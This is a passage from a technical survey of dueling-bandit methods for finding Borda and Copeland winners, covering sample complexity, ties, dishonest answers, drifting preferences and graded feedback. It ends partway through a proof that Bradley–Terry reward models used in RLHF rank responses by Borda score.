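
This is the best possible for the average, up to a constant. Option i could be the Condorcet winner only if all its losses were wins, and a duel with its strongest opponent gives the most evidence against that. In the four-option matrix, where option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.51, the sum over the winner's row is 30,000. The sum over the clearest losses is only about 10,008, because option 2 beats options 3 and 4 with probability 0.99.

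However, Karnin's method also needs comparisons for exploration. Their number doesn't depend on δ but grows at least as fast as n², so they make up most of the total when the list of options is long and δ is ordinary.

### Finding a strong opponent and confirming the loss

The method of Saad and colleagues doesn't look for each option's strongest opponent if a slightly weaker one is easier to find. Suppose the learner accepts any of the s_i strongest opponents of option i. It then has to pay for confirming the losses, which takes on the order of

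log(1/δ) · Σ_{i ≠ w} 1/γ_i(s_i)²

duels, and for finding the opponents, which takes on the order of

Σ_{i ≠ w} n/(s_i · γ_i(s_i)²) + log(1/δ) · max_{i ≠ w} n/(s_i · γ_i(s_i)²)

The ratio n/s_i appears because about one in n/s_i randomly chosen opponents is strong enough, and detecting each one takes on the order of 1/γ² duels. The method does nearly as well as it would with the best choice of the s_i, without needing that choice as input, and it never does much worse than the bound based on the winner's row.

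For example, suppose one of 1,000 options loses to a single opponent with a gap of 0.4 and to 99 others with a gap of 0.1. Finding the strongest opponent takes about 6,250 duels, and confirming the loss takes another 6.25·ln(1/δ). Finding any one of the 100 opponents that beat it takes only about 1,000 duels, but confirming the loss takes another 100·ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.05, the totals are about 6,270 and 1,300, leaving out constants and the term with the maximum. Looking for the strongest opponent takes fewer duels only when δ is below about 10⁻²⁴.

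The bound of Saad and colleagues can be much smaller than the earlier ones. Suppose a Condorcet winner beats each of 1,000 others with probability 0.51, and those others form a circle in which each beats about half of the rest with probability 0.9. With δ = 0.05 and without constants or extra logarithms, the bound based on the winner's row is about 30 million duels, Karnin's is about 16 million, and that of Saad and colleagues is about 31,000. The omitted logarithms matter here, because Saad and colleagues leave out a factor that includes the sixth power of a logarithm. Their formula shows how the number of duels grows but doesn't predict the number itself.

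The method achieves this bound by working in rounds and discarding an eighth of the remaining candidates in each. It scores a candidate by combining its result against a strong opponent, which may already have been discarded, with its poorer results against the other remaining candidates. The poorer results help because at least a quarter of the remaining candidates must each lose to, or tie with, at least a quarter of them.

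Saad and colleagues tested the method on artificial matrices in which most pairs of inferior options were exactly even. With 64 options, it needed fewer duels than Maiti and colleagues' method, while Karnin's became competitive when the uneven pairs had large gaps. With 100 to 900 options, the number of duels Karnin's method needed grew much faster. Saad and colleagues scaled down the theoretical constants in all three methods, so the proven error guarantees may not apply to these runs.

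The larger test also isn't where strong opponents should help most, because the winner beat every other option by at least 0.3, which already made its row very informative. The formulas give a sum of at most about 11 per option for that row, compared with about 42 for finding strong opponents elsewhere. So any advantage over Maiti and colleagues' method in that test probably comes from constants and logarithmic factors.

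### Why the average can be misleading

Karnin's bound doesn't include the term with the maximum because it applies to the average number of duels. Saad and colleagues bound the number of duels that the method stays below with probability 1 − δ, which can be much higher than the average.

Suppose there are 100 options and the winner beats each of the others with probability 0.505. Option 2 loses to one other opponent with probability 0.51 and is almost exactly even with the rest. Every other option loses to many opponents with a gap of 0.4. As δ approaches zero, the average number of comparisons grows like 10,600·ln(1/δ), again ignoring constants. The number of comparisons that holds with probability 1 − δ grows like 1,000,000·ln(1/δ).

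The difference comes from looking for the opponent that beats option 2. With probability about δ, chance results hide this opponent's advantage for on the order of ln(1/δ)/0.01² duels. Until the advantage shows, the learner has no basis for favoring this opponent, so it duels option 2 against each of the others about as many times. Such runs are too rare to raise the average number of duels much, but a guarantee with probability 1 − δ has to allow for them. Only the option that requires the most duels counts in this term, because the learner is very unlikely to get such misleading results for many options at once.

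Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their result up to logarithmic factors. For any matrix without ties, they construct another with the same winner, the same best choice of the s_i and the same gaps at those positions, on which every reliable method needs that many duels with probability at least δ. The bound therefore applies to the hardest matrix with these features. A particular matrix may be easier, for example if its other entries make the strong opponents easier to identify.

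### What transitivity saves

The transitive variant of POCOWISTA assumes that the options have a consistent order (weak stochastic transitivity), so it can find a Copeland winner without making on the order of n² comparisons. The first option in that order is the Condorcet winner, so L is zero.

In the worst case, assuming weak transitivity saves few comparisons beyond those saved by assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. Saad and colleagues show that their lower bounds also apply to methods that only have to work on transitive matrices. Their proof moves the large and small gaps around without changing which option wins any pair, so a learner who knows that an order exists may still have to search for the losses with large gaps.

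A stronger assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, says that if i ranks above j and j above k, then p_ik is at least as large as both p_ij and p_jk. Every other option then has its clearest loss against the winner, so an algorithm doesn't have to search for the opponent that beats it most clearly. The sum over the winner's row therefore equals the sum over the clearest losses, and the method of Maiti and colleagues is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this assumption, but the example with 1,000 options in a circle doesn't, because those options lose more heavily to one another than to the winner.

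Fewer duels are also needed when the top cycle is small. The top cycle is the smallest group in which every option beats every option outside the group. If it contains k options and duels are noiseless, Dey's method finds all the Copeland winners using on the order of nk·log n duels. A Copeland winner is always in this group and loses to at most (k − 1)/2 options, all in the group. So the method in *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* needs only on the order of nk duels, however many cycles there are among the options below the group.

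## Which winner is cheaper to find, and which is the better target?

Which winner takes fewer comparisons to find depends on the preference matrix. Finding a Borda winner takes many comparisons when the best average scores are close together, while finding a Copeland winner takes many when the pairs that decide it are close to even, so one can be easy to find when the other is hard.

### Two matrices with opposite costs

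In the four-option matrix, about 450 duels are enough to find the Borda winner, while a Copeland learner needs about 15,000 just to find out which of options 1 and 2 beats the other.

In an example with 101 options, option 1 beats each of the other 100 with probability 0.6. Option 2 beats each of the remaining 99 with probability 0.6, and those 99 are evenly matched with one another. Option 1 is both the Borda winner and the Copeland winner.

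| | Borda score | Borda gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.600 | – | – |
| Option 2 | 0.598 | 0.002 | 250,000 |
| Each of the other 99 | 0.498 | 0.102 | 96 |

The last column adds up to about 260,000 over all the inferior options, nearly all of it from option 2. To prove that option 1 is the Copeland winner, we only need to show that it beats the 100 others, since no other option can then match its score. Each of those pairs has a gap of 0.1 and contributes 1/0.1² = 100, so the corresponding sum is only 100 · 100 = 10,000.

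These sums are not numbers of duels, because each comes with its own constants and logarithmic factors. With δ = 0.05, the general lower bound for Borda winners is only about 6,600 duels here, but its proof gives a much higher figure for option 2 alone. Raising option 2's chances against the 99 weak options from 0.6 to slightly above 0.602 would make it the Borda winner, and a method that is reliable on every matrix needs about 310,000 duels on average to rule this out.

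A Copeland learner can find the winner with about 120,000 duels. It first gives every option 500 duels against random opponents, which makes options 1 and 2 stand out. It then duels these two until one is clearly better, and duels that one against each of the other 99. Each of these 100 pairs takes roughly 700 duels if the learner uses POCOWISTA's test to decide which option is better and divides the risk of error among all 5,050 pairs.

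This works only because the learner avoids the even pairs. Zoghi and colleagues assume that no pair is exactly even, and their solver would get stuck on this matrix as soon as it drew two of the 99 weak options. Preference-based racing, which duels all open pairs in turn, would need several million duels to confirm option 1's wins.

Pairs like these also matter in real data. The regret bound for Zoghi and colleagues' other method, Copeland Confidence Bound, depends only on pairs that involve a Copeland winner or help rule out a rival. For their matrix of 136 search rankers, using the smallest gap in the matrix instead would have made the bound 1,419 times as large.

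### Small errors in the probabilities

A Borda learner can also avoid most of the duels by accepting a near-winner. If any option with a score within 0.1 of the best will do, plain sampling needs about 154,000 duels for the 101 options. It then returns option 1 or option 2, whose scores differ by only 0.002.

Tolerances suit Borda scores because they change smoothly with the pairwise probabilities. If one probability p_ij changes by η, the scores of i and j change by η/(n − 1) in opposite directions. If every estimated probability is within η of the truth, so is every estimated score, and the option with the highest estimated score has a true score within 2η of the best. A Copeland score changes only when one of the option's probabilities crosses 1/2, and it then changes in a jump.

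Katariya and colleagues argue that this makes the Borda winner more robust to estimation errors, for example when the matrix comes from a small sample of voters. They are right about matrices like the four-option one, where every estimate could be off by 0.15 without changing the Borda winner, while an error of just over 0.01 in p_12 is enough to change the Copeland winner.

In the 101-option matrix, by contrast, errors below 0.1 never change the Copeland winner, but raising option 2's chances against the weak options by 0.003 changes the Borda winner. So small errors can still make the learner name the wrong Borda winner. Borda's advantage is that the option it names will have only a slightly lower Borda score.

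For Copeland winners, it is hard to say what a near-winner is. The tolerance that Zoghi and colleagues use allows a few extra losses, but the learner still has to settle every pair it draws, however close. The 2018 survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul describes a tolerance for the pairs themselves. An option's wins by more than ε count as certain, and its pairs within ε of even count as possible wins. One option then ranks above another only if its certain wins outnumber the other's certain and possible wins together. (The survey prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would put options 1 and 2 of the four-option matrix above each other.)

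With ε = 0.02, the four-option matrix gives these results:

| | Certain wins | Certain and possible wins |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 4 | 0 | 1 |

The only ranking that still holds is option 2 above option 4. Options 1, 2 and 3 are all acceptable answers, even though option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.99. This is because option 3's comparison with option 1 can be counted in its favor, while option 2's can't. If the learner instead ignores differences of up to 0.02 between Borda scores, option 2 is still the only acceptable answer.

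### The pool of opponents

A Borda score is an average over the other options in the pool, so adding options can change the Borda winner even if nobody's opinion of the existing options changes. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.8. A wins under both rules, and C loses to both A and B. The table shows the effect of adding copies of C.

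| Pool | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Borda winner | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.300 | A | A |
| One equally good copy of C added | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.367 | B | A |
| Three slightly worse copies of C added | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.720 | C | A |

In the second row, the copy of C beats C with probability 0.5 and has the same win probabilities as C against A and B. B gains because it beats C more often than A does, and C now counts twice. An approximate copy has the same effect. If A beat the copy with probability 0.61 and B beat it with probability 0.79, B would still win.

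In the third row, the copies do as well as C against A and B, but everyone prefers C to each copy. Each copy could be C's text with a typo added. These wins raise C's Borda score above those of A and B, even though both beat C. Any option can become the Borda winner this way, as long as no rival beats it with certainty. As the number of slightly worse copies grows, its score approaches 1, while a rival's score approaches that rival's chance of beating it.

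The same thing can happen in elections. Social choice theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) shows that replacing a candidate with k clones on a single ballot gives k − 1 extra Borda points to every candidate ranked above it and to the highest-ranked clone, while candidates ranked below it gain nothing. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, therefore call the Borda count "clone-positive", meaning that clones improve a candidate's chances. Under plurality voting, clones reduce a candidate's chances by splitting the vote.

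The Copeland winner stayed the same throughout the table because A beats C and all its copies. More generally, copies of an option outside the top cycle can't change the Copeland winner as long as they lose to every member of the cycle. Copeland winners always come from the top cycle, and each such copy adds one point to every member's score.

Copying an option inside the cycle, however, can change the Copeland winners. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 1, and all three beat every other option. The three tie as Copeland winners. If someone adds an exact copy of option 1, option 3 beats both the original and the copy, and becomes the only winner. If ties counted as wins, option 3 would share first place with option 1 and its copy, but option 2 would still drop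 out.

Dudík and colleagues consider this a major drawback, because a learner that chooses among a large set of decision rules may have many identical ones in its pool. They propose choosing a lottery over the options that has at least an even chance against each of them, which they call a von Neumann winner. It always exists, and adding copies of an option makes no difference because they share the original's probability. In more than a million matrices sampled from web-search data, the lottery never used more than five options. But a lottery doesn't help someone who has to name a single option.

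There are also voting rules that are immune to perfect clones, but near-copies can still affect them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two candidates are from being clones, for example by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, none of the three well-known clone-proof rules in the paper keeps its guarantee when this share is above zero, however small. In practice the problem is milder. In data from Scottish local elections, small-group deliberations and figure skating, removing one of two similar candidates was less likely to change the winner the closer they were to being clones.

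A Borda learner that can recognize copies can correct for them by drawing a group of similar options first and then a member of that group. In the second row of the table, this restores A's score to 0.625 and B's to 0.575. The hard part is deciding what counts as a copy. Developers face the same question when they train reward models, because the usual training objectives implicitly apply a Borda count (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

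### The case for majorities

The Borda and Copeland winners are often different. When Zoghi and colleagues sampled smaller sets from their 136 search rankers, the two overlapped in only 51% of the resulting matrices. All of these sets came from one matrix based on simulated clicks, so the figure may differ for other data.

Zoghi and colleagues argue that if one option is preferred to every other (the Condorcet winner), there is good reason to insist on it, because a majority would prefer it to anything else the learner named. The Copeland rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the Borda rule may not. Bengs and colleagues add that most other solutions proposed for tournaments with cycles include the Copeland winners, so a Copeland winner is usually acceptable under those rules too.

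This argument is weaker when there is no Condorcet winner, because for every option there is then another that a majority prefers. Dudík and colleagues give a matrix with five options in which one option is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet another option beats it with probability 0.75.

Pivato (2014) shows that if the benefits people get from the options are distributed in a certain way, a Condorcet winner exists and also has the highest total benefit. This responds to a common objection to majority rule, which is that a slim majority with a mild preference can outvote a large minority with a strong one. Pivato finds that some plausible random models of preferences meet the condition with very high probability in large populations. But someone who has only a preference matrix can't check the condition, because the matrix doesn't record how much anyone benefits.

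### The case for Borda

The t-shirt example by Katariya and colleagues is an argument for rewarding wide margins. Because the Borda rule rewards them, it can pass over a majority favorite. But it never picks an option that loses to all the others, since such an option scores below 1/2 and the average score is always 1/2.

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a more general argument. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. Maskin considers this too strict because it prevents a voting rule from accounting for the strength of preferences. Maskin's weaker condition also lets the rule consider how many other options each voter ranks between the two. The Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition along with several other axioms that nearly all voting rules satisfy.

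Maskin's proof relies on a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that small changes in voters' preferences shouldn't change the outcome too much. This axiom is close to the stability that makes tolerances work for Borda scores.

However, if the pool contains copies, the number of options ranked between two others is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one to the other. Adding three worse copies of C can put three more places between C and a rival without anyone caring more about the difference. The probabilities in a preference matrix can also fail to measure strength of preference. If a new person with a fixed opinion judges each duel, p_ij = 0.99 means that 99% of people prefer i to j, perhaps only slightly. A Borda score then rewards wide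 agreement, which may be worth rewarding but is different from strong preference.

The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda with an argument from symmetry, summarized in a SIAM News passage that is quoted on the critical web page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. He argues that if three voters rank three options in rotation, so that each option comes first, second and third once, the result should be a tie. The same holds for two voters with opposite rankings. According to him, only the Borda count treats both cases as ties. A Copeland learner would also declare a tie if the three voters in rotation were the whole electorate, so the two rules differ only when there are other voters.

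For example, suppose three voters rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 3 to 2 and is the Copeland winner. Y is the Borda winner, with 7 points against 6 for X and 2 for Z. Now add six voters, two with each of the rankings Z, Y, X; Y, X, Z; and X, Z, Y. Together they give every option 6 points, so the Borda result doesn't change. But Y now beats X by 6 to 5 and becomes the Copeland winner. On Saari's view, six voters whose preferences cancel out have changed the majority result. A defender of majority rule can answer that their preferences don't cancel out, since four of the six prefer Y to X.

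Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) argues that the Borda count uses more information than other methods, because pairwise votes discard much of what full rankings contain. This applies less to dueling bandits, because a learner that sees only duels never has the full rankings, and the matrix p_ij determines both winners. The only information that the Copeland rule discards and the Borda rule keeps is the size of each majority.

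The dispute is still open. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, rejects both Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for Borda. Saari replied in *Which is better*.

The better target depends on how the winner will be used. If it will face many opponents like those in the pool, its Borda score is the share of those contests it can expect to win, which is a good reason to maximize that score. If people could later call a straight vote between the winner and any alternative, only a Condorcet winner would win every such vote, and the Copeland rule will find it if it exists. The Copeland rule is also safer when anyone can add options to the pool, because adding copies of a weak option can't change its result.

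## What changes when people see ties, change their minds or answer adversarially?

The methods so far assume that people always prefer one of the two options and that the probabilities p_ij never change. In practice, people find two options equally good, change their tastes, and sometimes answer carelessly or dishonestly. Research on ties still aims to identify the winner in few duels. Most research on changing preferences bounds regret instead, because the winner may change over time.

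### Ties

Bengs and colleagues designed POCOWISTA for duels with three outcomes. Option i wins with probability p_ij, option j wins with probability p_ji, and the person is indifferent with probability e_ij. If the most likely outcome is a win, the winning option gets one Copeland point. If it is indifference, each option gets half a point. When nobody is ever indifferent, an option's total is its ordinary Copeland score.

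The learner counts all three outcomes of a pair's duels (win, loss or tie) but tests only whether the most frequent one is really more likely than the second most frequent. If these two outcomes have probabilities q₁ and q₂, settling the pair takes on the order of q₁/(q₁ − q₂)² duels, times a logarithm. The method still returns a Copeland winner with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengs and colleagues ran their experiments only on duels without ties, so it is unclear how well the three-outcome version works in practice.

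A simpler approach is to replace each tie with a coin flip. Option i then wins with probability p_ij + e_ij/2, which differs from 1/2 by (p_ij − p_ji)/2. The table compares the two approaches on four pairs. Its duel counts are for a 5% chance of error and assume that the observed shares match the probabilities.

| i wins | j wins | Tie | Result when recording ties | Result when flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
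| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | tie, about 50 duels | never settled |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | never settled | never settled |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | tie, about 4,500 duels | i beats j, about 1,300 duels |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | tie, about 190,000 duels | i beats j, about 40 duels |

In the first row most people are indifferent, and in the second most people have a preference but split evenly. The coin flip turns both into a probability of exactly 1/2, so no number of duels can settle which item is preferred. Recording ties solves this problem only in the first row. In the last row, the three-outcome rule calls the pair a tie although 49 people prefer i for every one who prefers j, and it needs a huge number of duels to do so.

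The two approaches can also produce different winners. Suppose A wins 35% of its duels against B, loses 25% and ties 40%. C has the same record against A, and B wins 70% of its duels against C and loses 20%. With half points, B is the only Copeland winner, with 1.5 points against 1 for A and 0.5 for C. With coin flips, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three are Copeland winners with 1 point each.

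Ties cause less trouble for Borda scores. The learner can count a tie as half a win for each option, which gives the same average as breaking the tie with a coin flip, but with less noise. In the first row of the table, the variance of a duel's outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so the same precision takes about 40% as many duels. The Borda reduction still works because Hoeffding's inequality covers any outcome between 0 and 1.

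### A fixed share of dishonest answers

Suppose a fraction α of the answers comes from people who want a rival to beat the Borda winner, and the rest are honest. The adversarial people do the most damage by always voting against the Borda winner and for the rival. This reduces the Borda gap from Δ to (1 − α)Δ − α, so the Borda winner still wins if α is below Δ/(1 + Δ).

In the four-option matrix, the Borda winner stays the same with up to about 24% dishonest answers. The Copeland winner loses its place at 2%, because it beats option 2 with probability only 0.51. The order is reversed in the 101-option matrix, where the Borda gap of 0.002 allows only 0.2% dishonest answers, while the Copeland winner's margin of 0.6 to 0.4 allows nearly 17%. More duels don't help in either case, because they only make the estimates of the distorted probabilities more precise.

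### Preferences that change arbitrarily

In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) drop the assumption of fixed probabilities. Each round has its own preference matrix, and the sequence of matrices can be arbitrary as long as it doesn't depend on the learner's choices. The best option is the one with the highest total Borda score over all T rounds. The regret in each round is this option's Borda score in that round minus the average score of the two options in the duel.

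"Adversarial" here means that the guarantee holds for the worst possible sequence, not that the learner can detect lies. The scores come from the probabilities of the answers people actually give, so if people lie, low regret means doing well on scores based on those lies.

The Dueling-EXP3 algorithm draws both options independently from the same distribution, which favors options with high estimated totals but gives every option some minimum probability. If it draws i first and j second, with probabilities q_i and q_j, a win for i adds 1/(n·q_i·q_j) to i's estimated total. Dividing by q_i·q_j corrects for the unequal draws, as in the Borda reduction with unequal opponents, so the estimate is right on average in every round, whatever the matrix is.

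Dueling-EXP3's regret is at most 6·(n·ln n)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and Saha and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order n^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in the worst case. In ordinary bandits, where each pull shows a payout, regret of order √(nT) is possible. For 10 options and a million rounds, n^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is about 21,500 and √(nT) is about 3,200. With its constant and logarithmic factor included, the bound for Dueling-EXP3 is about 171,000, or 0.17 per round.

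### Why learning a Borda score costs so much regret

The lower bound comes from a single fixed matrix, so it does not depend on preferences changing. In this matrix, half of the options are good and half are bad. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for the best option, which beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. Two options from the same half are equally likely to beat each other.

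Duels between good options are all even, so they give no information about which is best. To find the best option, the learner has to make good options duel bad ones. The Borda scores are about 0.7 for good options and 0.3 for bad ones, so each of these duels adds about 0.2 to the regret. The learner needs on the order of n/ε² of them, so the total regret from finding the winner is also on the order of n/ε². If it settles on some other good option without searching, its regret is on the order of εT. The two regrets are equal when ε is about (n/T)^(1/3), and both are then on the order of n^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

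In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can test a nearly best option by pulling it, which adds only ε regret each time. The search adds about n/ε regret in total, and balancing this against εT gives √(nT).

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) supports this explanation. Weak regret counts only the better option in each duel, so pairing a good option with a poor one adds no extra regret. Hilgendorf proves a bound of order √(nT·log n) on weak regret for Borda winners, even when preferences change arbitrarily. Weak regret makes sense when a poor second option does little harm, for example if a user can ignore it.

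Regret is also lower when there is a clear winner. Saha and colleagues study the case where preferences may change, but one option's average Borda score so far is always at least Δ above every other option's. Their method compares random pairs until one option's confidence interval lies above all the others, then compares that option with itself. Its regret is of order (n/Δ²)·log(nT/δ), compared with n/Δ times a logarithm in ordinary bandits. The method also identifies the right option with probability at least 1 − δ.

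The general T^(2/3) bound is much less informative about identification. If preferences are fixed, the learner can name an option at random from those it has played, and its expected shortfall in Borda score is the regret divided by T. Reducing this shortfall to ε takes on the order of n/ε³ rounds, ignoring logarithms, while methods designed to find a near-winner need only n/ε². If preferences can change arbitrarily, later rounds could overturn any early answer.

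*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) extends the problem to sequences of decisions. For example, the pair of items that a website shows may affect what the user looks at next. With H steps in each sequence, S possible situations and T sequences, the lowest achievable regret is of order (H³Sn)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms, once T is large enough. If the pair did not affect the next situation, the regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 for eight steps. The regret is larger because the duels that reveal the Borda winner can also lead to worse situations for the rest of the sequence.

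### Preferences that drift

If tastes change during the experiment, the option with the best total may be a poor choice most of the time. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, therefore compare the learner with the current Borda winner in each round. Suppose there are L periods of equal length and the preferences stay fixed within each. Each period costs about n^(1/3)·(T/L)^(2/3) in regret, so the total is of order

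L^(1/3) · n^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

With eight periods, the regret is about twice as large as with one. Suk and Agarwal prove that this is the best possible growth rate and give a method that achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing L.

In the paper's upper bound, L counts only changes that matter. An option becomes unsafe once its total shortfall over some stretch of r rounds reaches n^(1/3)·r^(2/3), which is about the regret that learning would incur over that stretch. A new period begins only when every option has become unsafe since the current period began. Two nearly equal options can therefore swap the lead in every round within a single period.

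The method keeps a list of safe options and mostly duels those, but it also continues to draw from all options to estimate Borda scores. At random times it considers every option again for a while, in case a discarded one has improved. When it has ruled out every option, it starts again. The number of computing steps grows like n·T², which is impractical for millions of rounds.

Suk and Agarwal also generalize the Borda score by giving each opponent j a weight w_j:

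Σ_j w_j · p_ij

Equal weights give the Borda score, except that each option's score also includes a duel with itself. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner w, option i's shortfall is p_wi − 1/2, which is its usual Condorcet regret. Since the Condorcet winner is unknown, the learner has to track the scores for every possible w.

A new regret bound applies when the Condorcet winner changes over time, provided that in each round one option does at least as well as any other against every opponent. An earlier bound grows with the square root of the number of times the winner changes, so it becomes useless if the winner changes every round. The new bound ignores changes between nearly equivalent winners. The framework behind it doesn't cover Copeland scores, which depend only on whether each probability is above 1/2.

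### One winner out of several options

A search page or a survey can show more than two options at once. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) studies a learner that fills m places with options and sees only which place won. In this model, the winner is distributed as if two of the places were picked at random and their options compared in an ordinary duel.

Under this model, showing more options can't reduce the number of queries. A learner that uses ordinary duels could produce the same feedback by picking a random pair and running the duel without recording which option lost. Real choices may be more informative, since someone who picks the best of five answers has probably compared it with all the others.

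Akash and colleagues reduce the problem to duels by filling the places with copies of two options, i and j. With four places and two copies of each option, four of the six possible pairs contain both options and one contains two copies of i. If i beats j with probability 0.8, a copy of i wins with probability (4·0.8 + 1)/6 = 0.7. The margin over 0.5 shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, so telling which option is better takes about 2.25 times as many queries. When there are many places, the margin shrinks to about half its original size.

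They study regret and want one method that works well whether preferences are fixed or change arbitrarily. For Condorcet winners, their regret grows at the best possible rate in both cases. For Borda winners, their method starts by assuming that preferences are fixed. It measures every pair, then eliminates options with low scores while checking whether new results still match the first measurements. If they don't, it switches permanently to a method like Dueling-EXP3. With 10 options and a million rounds, the first measurements alone take about 22,000 rounds.

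If preferences are fixed, the main term in the upper bound on Borda regret is Σ n·log(nT)/Δ_i², where n is the number of options and Δ_i is the Borda gap of option i. The lower bound is of order Σ log(T)/Δ_i. For each inferior option, the two bounds differ by a factor of about n/Δ_i, which is 100 for 10 options and a gap of 0.1. In the March 2026 version, Akash and colleagues gave a stronger lower bound, with Δ_i² in place of Δ_i, so the bounds differed only by a factor of about n. The later journal version corrects that lower bound.

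Much of the remaining difference is probably avoidable. Saha and colleagues prove that some matrices require regret of order n/Δ², and their fixed-gap method achieves this up to a logarithm. When all gaps are equal, the upper bound by Akash and colleagues is larger by a factor of n, because their confidence intervals are about √n times wider than fixed preferences require. But the fixed-gap method relies on the gap persisting, so it doesn't offer the same protection against arbitrary changes.

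For arbitrary preferences, the Borda bound of Akash and colleagues matches the T^(2/3) lower bound up to logarithmic factors only when the number of rounds, T, is greater than n⁴, where n is the number of options. This threshold is 10,000 rounds for 10 options and 100 million for 100.

### Grades in place of duels

When the learner collects grades such as "good" or "bad", as in the work of Xu and colleagues, equal grades count as half a win for each option. If X_i and X_j are independent grades for options i and j, the probability that i wins is

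p_ij = P(X_i > X_j) + (1/2)·P(X_i = X_j)

Each grade for option i improves the estimate of its chances against every opponent, while a duel provides information about only one pair. Grading therefore helps most when the learner must settle many pairs. Suppose there are 100 options, all pairwise gaps are at least 0.1, and δ = 0.05. About 1,660 grades per option, or 166,000 in all, are enough to determine the winner of every pair. Settling each pair separately would take about 2.8 million duels.

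For Borda winners there is no such saving in general, because duels against random opponents already reduce the problem to one number per option. Grades still avoid some noise. Suppose one option always gets "good" and another gets it 98% of the time. If a coin flip breaks ties, the better option wins with probability only 0.51, and finding out which is better takes about 15,000 duels. With 250 grades for each option, the learner would expect five "bad" grades, all for the same option. If the two were equally good, five "bad" grades would all go to the same option only about 6% of the time. Recording ties and counting only the decisive duels would work about as well here, since about five of 250 duels would be decisive.

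These calculations are about identifying the winner, while Xu and colleagues' theorems are about regret. They prove that for Condorcet winners, using grades directly can reduce long-run regret by an arbitrarily large factor compared with any method that converts the grades into duels. For Borda winners, they prove that regret must grow like log(T)/Δ² on some problems, even with grades.

An example with four grades shows why. Option 1 always gets grade 3, and option 2 gets grade 2 or 4 with equal probability, so each beats the other with probability 0.5. Option 3 gets grades 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Option 1 beats option 3 with probability 0.75, and option 2 beats it with probability 0.675, so option 1 is the Borda winner. But the learner can find this out only by grading option 3 many times, and each time adds about 0.34 to its regret. In simulations of this example,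 a method that mostly graded the options that looked best did well at first, but its regret eventually exceeded that of a method that kept grading all three.

Grades can also lose information that a duel would reveal. Suppose every judge prefers i to j, but the strict half grade them 2 and 1 and the lenient half grade them 5 and 4. In a duel, i always wins. If the learner compares grades from different judges, i wins with probability only 0.75, because a strict judge's 2 for i loses to a lenient judge's 4 for j.

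## Why does a reward model trained on human comparisons rank options by Borda score?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of a language model's responses, then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. The reward model gives each response a single number, even when people disagree about which is better. Fitting it therefore turns conflicting choices into one ranking, much as a voting rule does.

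Most developers fit the reward model as if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. Write u_i for the reward of response i, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The model then predicts that i beats j with probability σ(u_i − u_j). Each comparison that i wins against j adds

−ln σ(u_i − u_j) = ln(1 + exp(u_j − u_i))

to the loss. This amount is close to zero if i's reward is far above j's and large if it is far below. The fitted rewards are the ones that make the total loss as small as possible.

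Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under ideal conditions these rewards rank the responses by Borda score. The result doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### The proof

Take one prompt with n possible responses, and suppose that people compare every pair equally often and that the data are unlimited. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

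L(u) = −Σ_{i<j} [p_ij · ln σ(u_i − u_j) + p_ji · ln σ(u_j − u_i)] + (λ/2) · Σ_i u_i²

The last term is a regularizer, a small penalty on large rewards. Without it, a response that won every comparison would get an infinite reward. With it, the loss has exactly one minimum, where the slope with respect to each reward is zero:

Σ_{j≠i} σ(u_i − u_j) + λ·u_i = Σ_{j≠i} p_ij

The right side is (n − 1)·s_i, the average number of wins response i would get if it were compared once with every other response. The sum on the left is the number of wins the fitted model predicts. So apart from the regularizer, each response's predicted win total equals its observed one.

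It remains to show that higher win totals go with higher rewards. Add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, and define

F(t) = λt + Σ_k σ(t − u_k)

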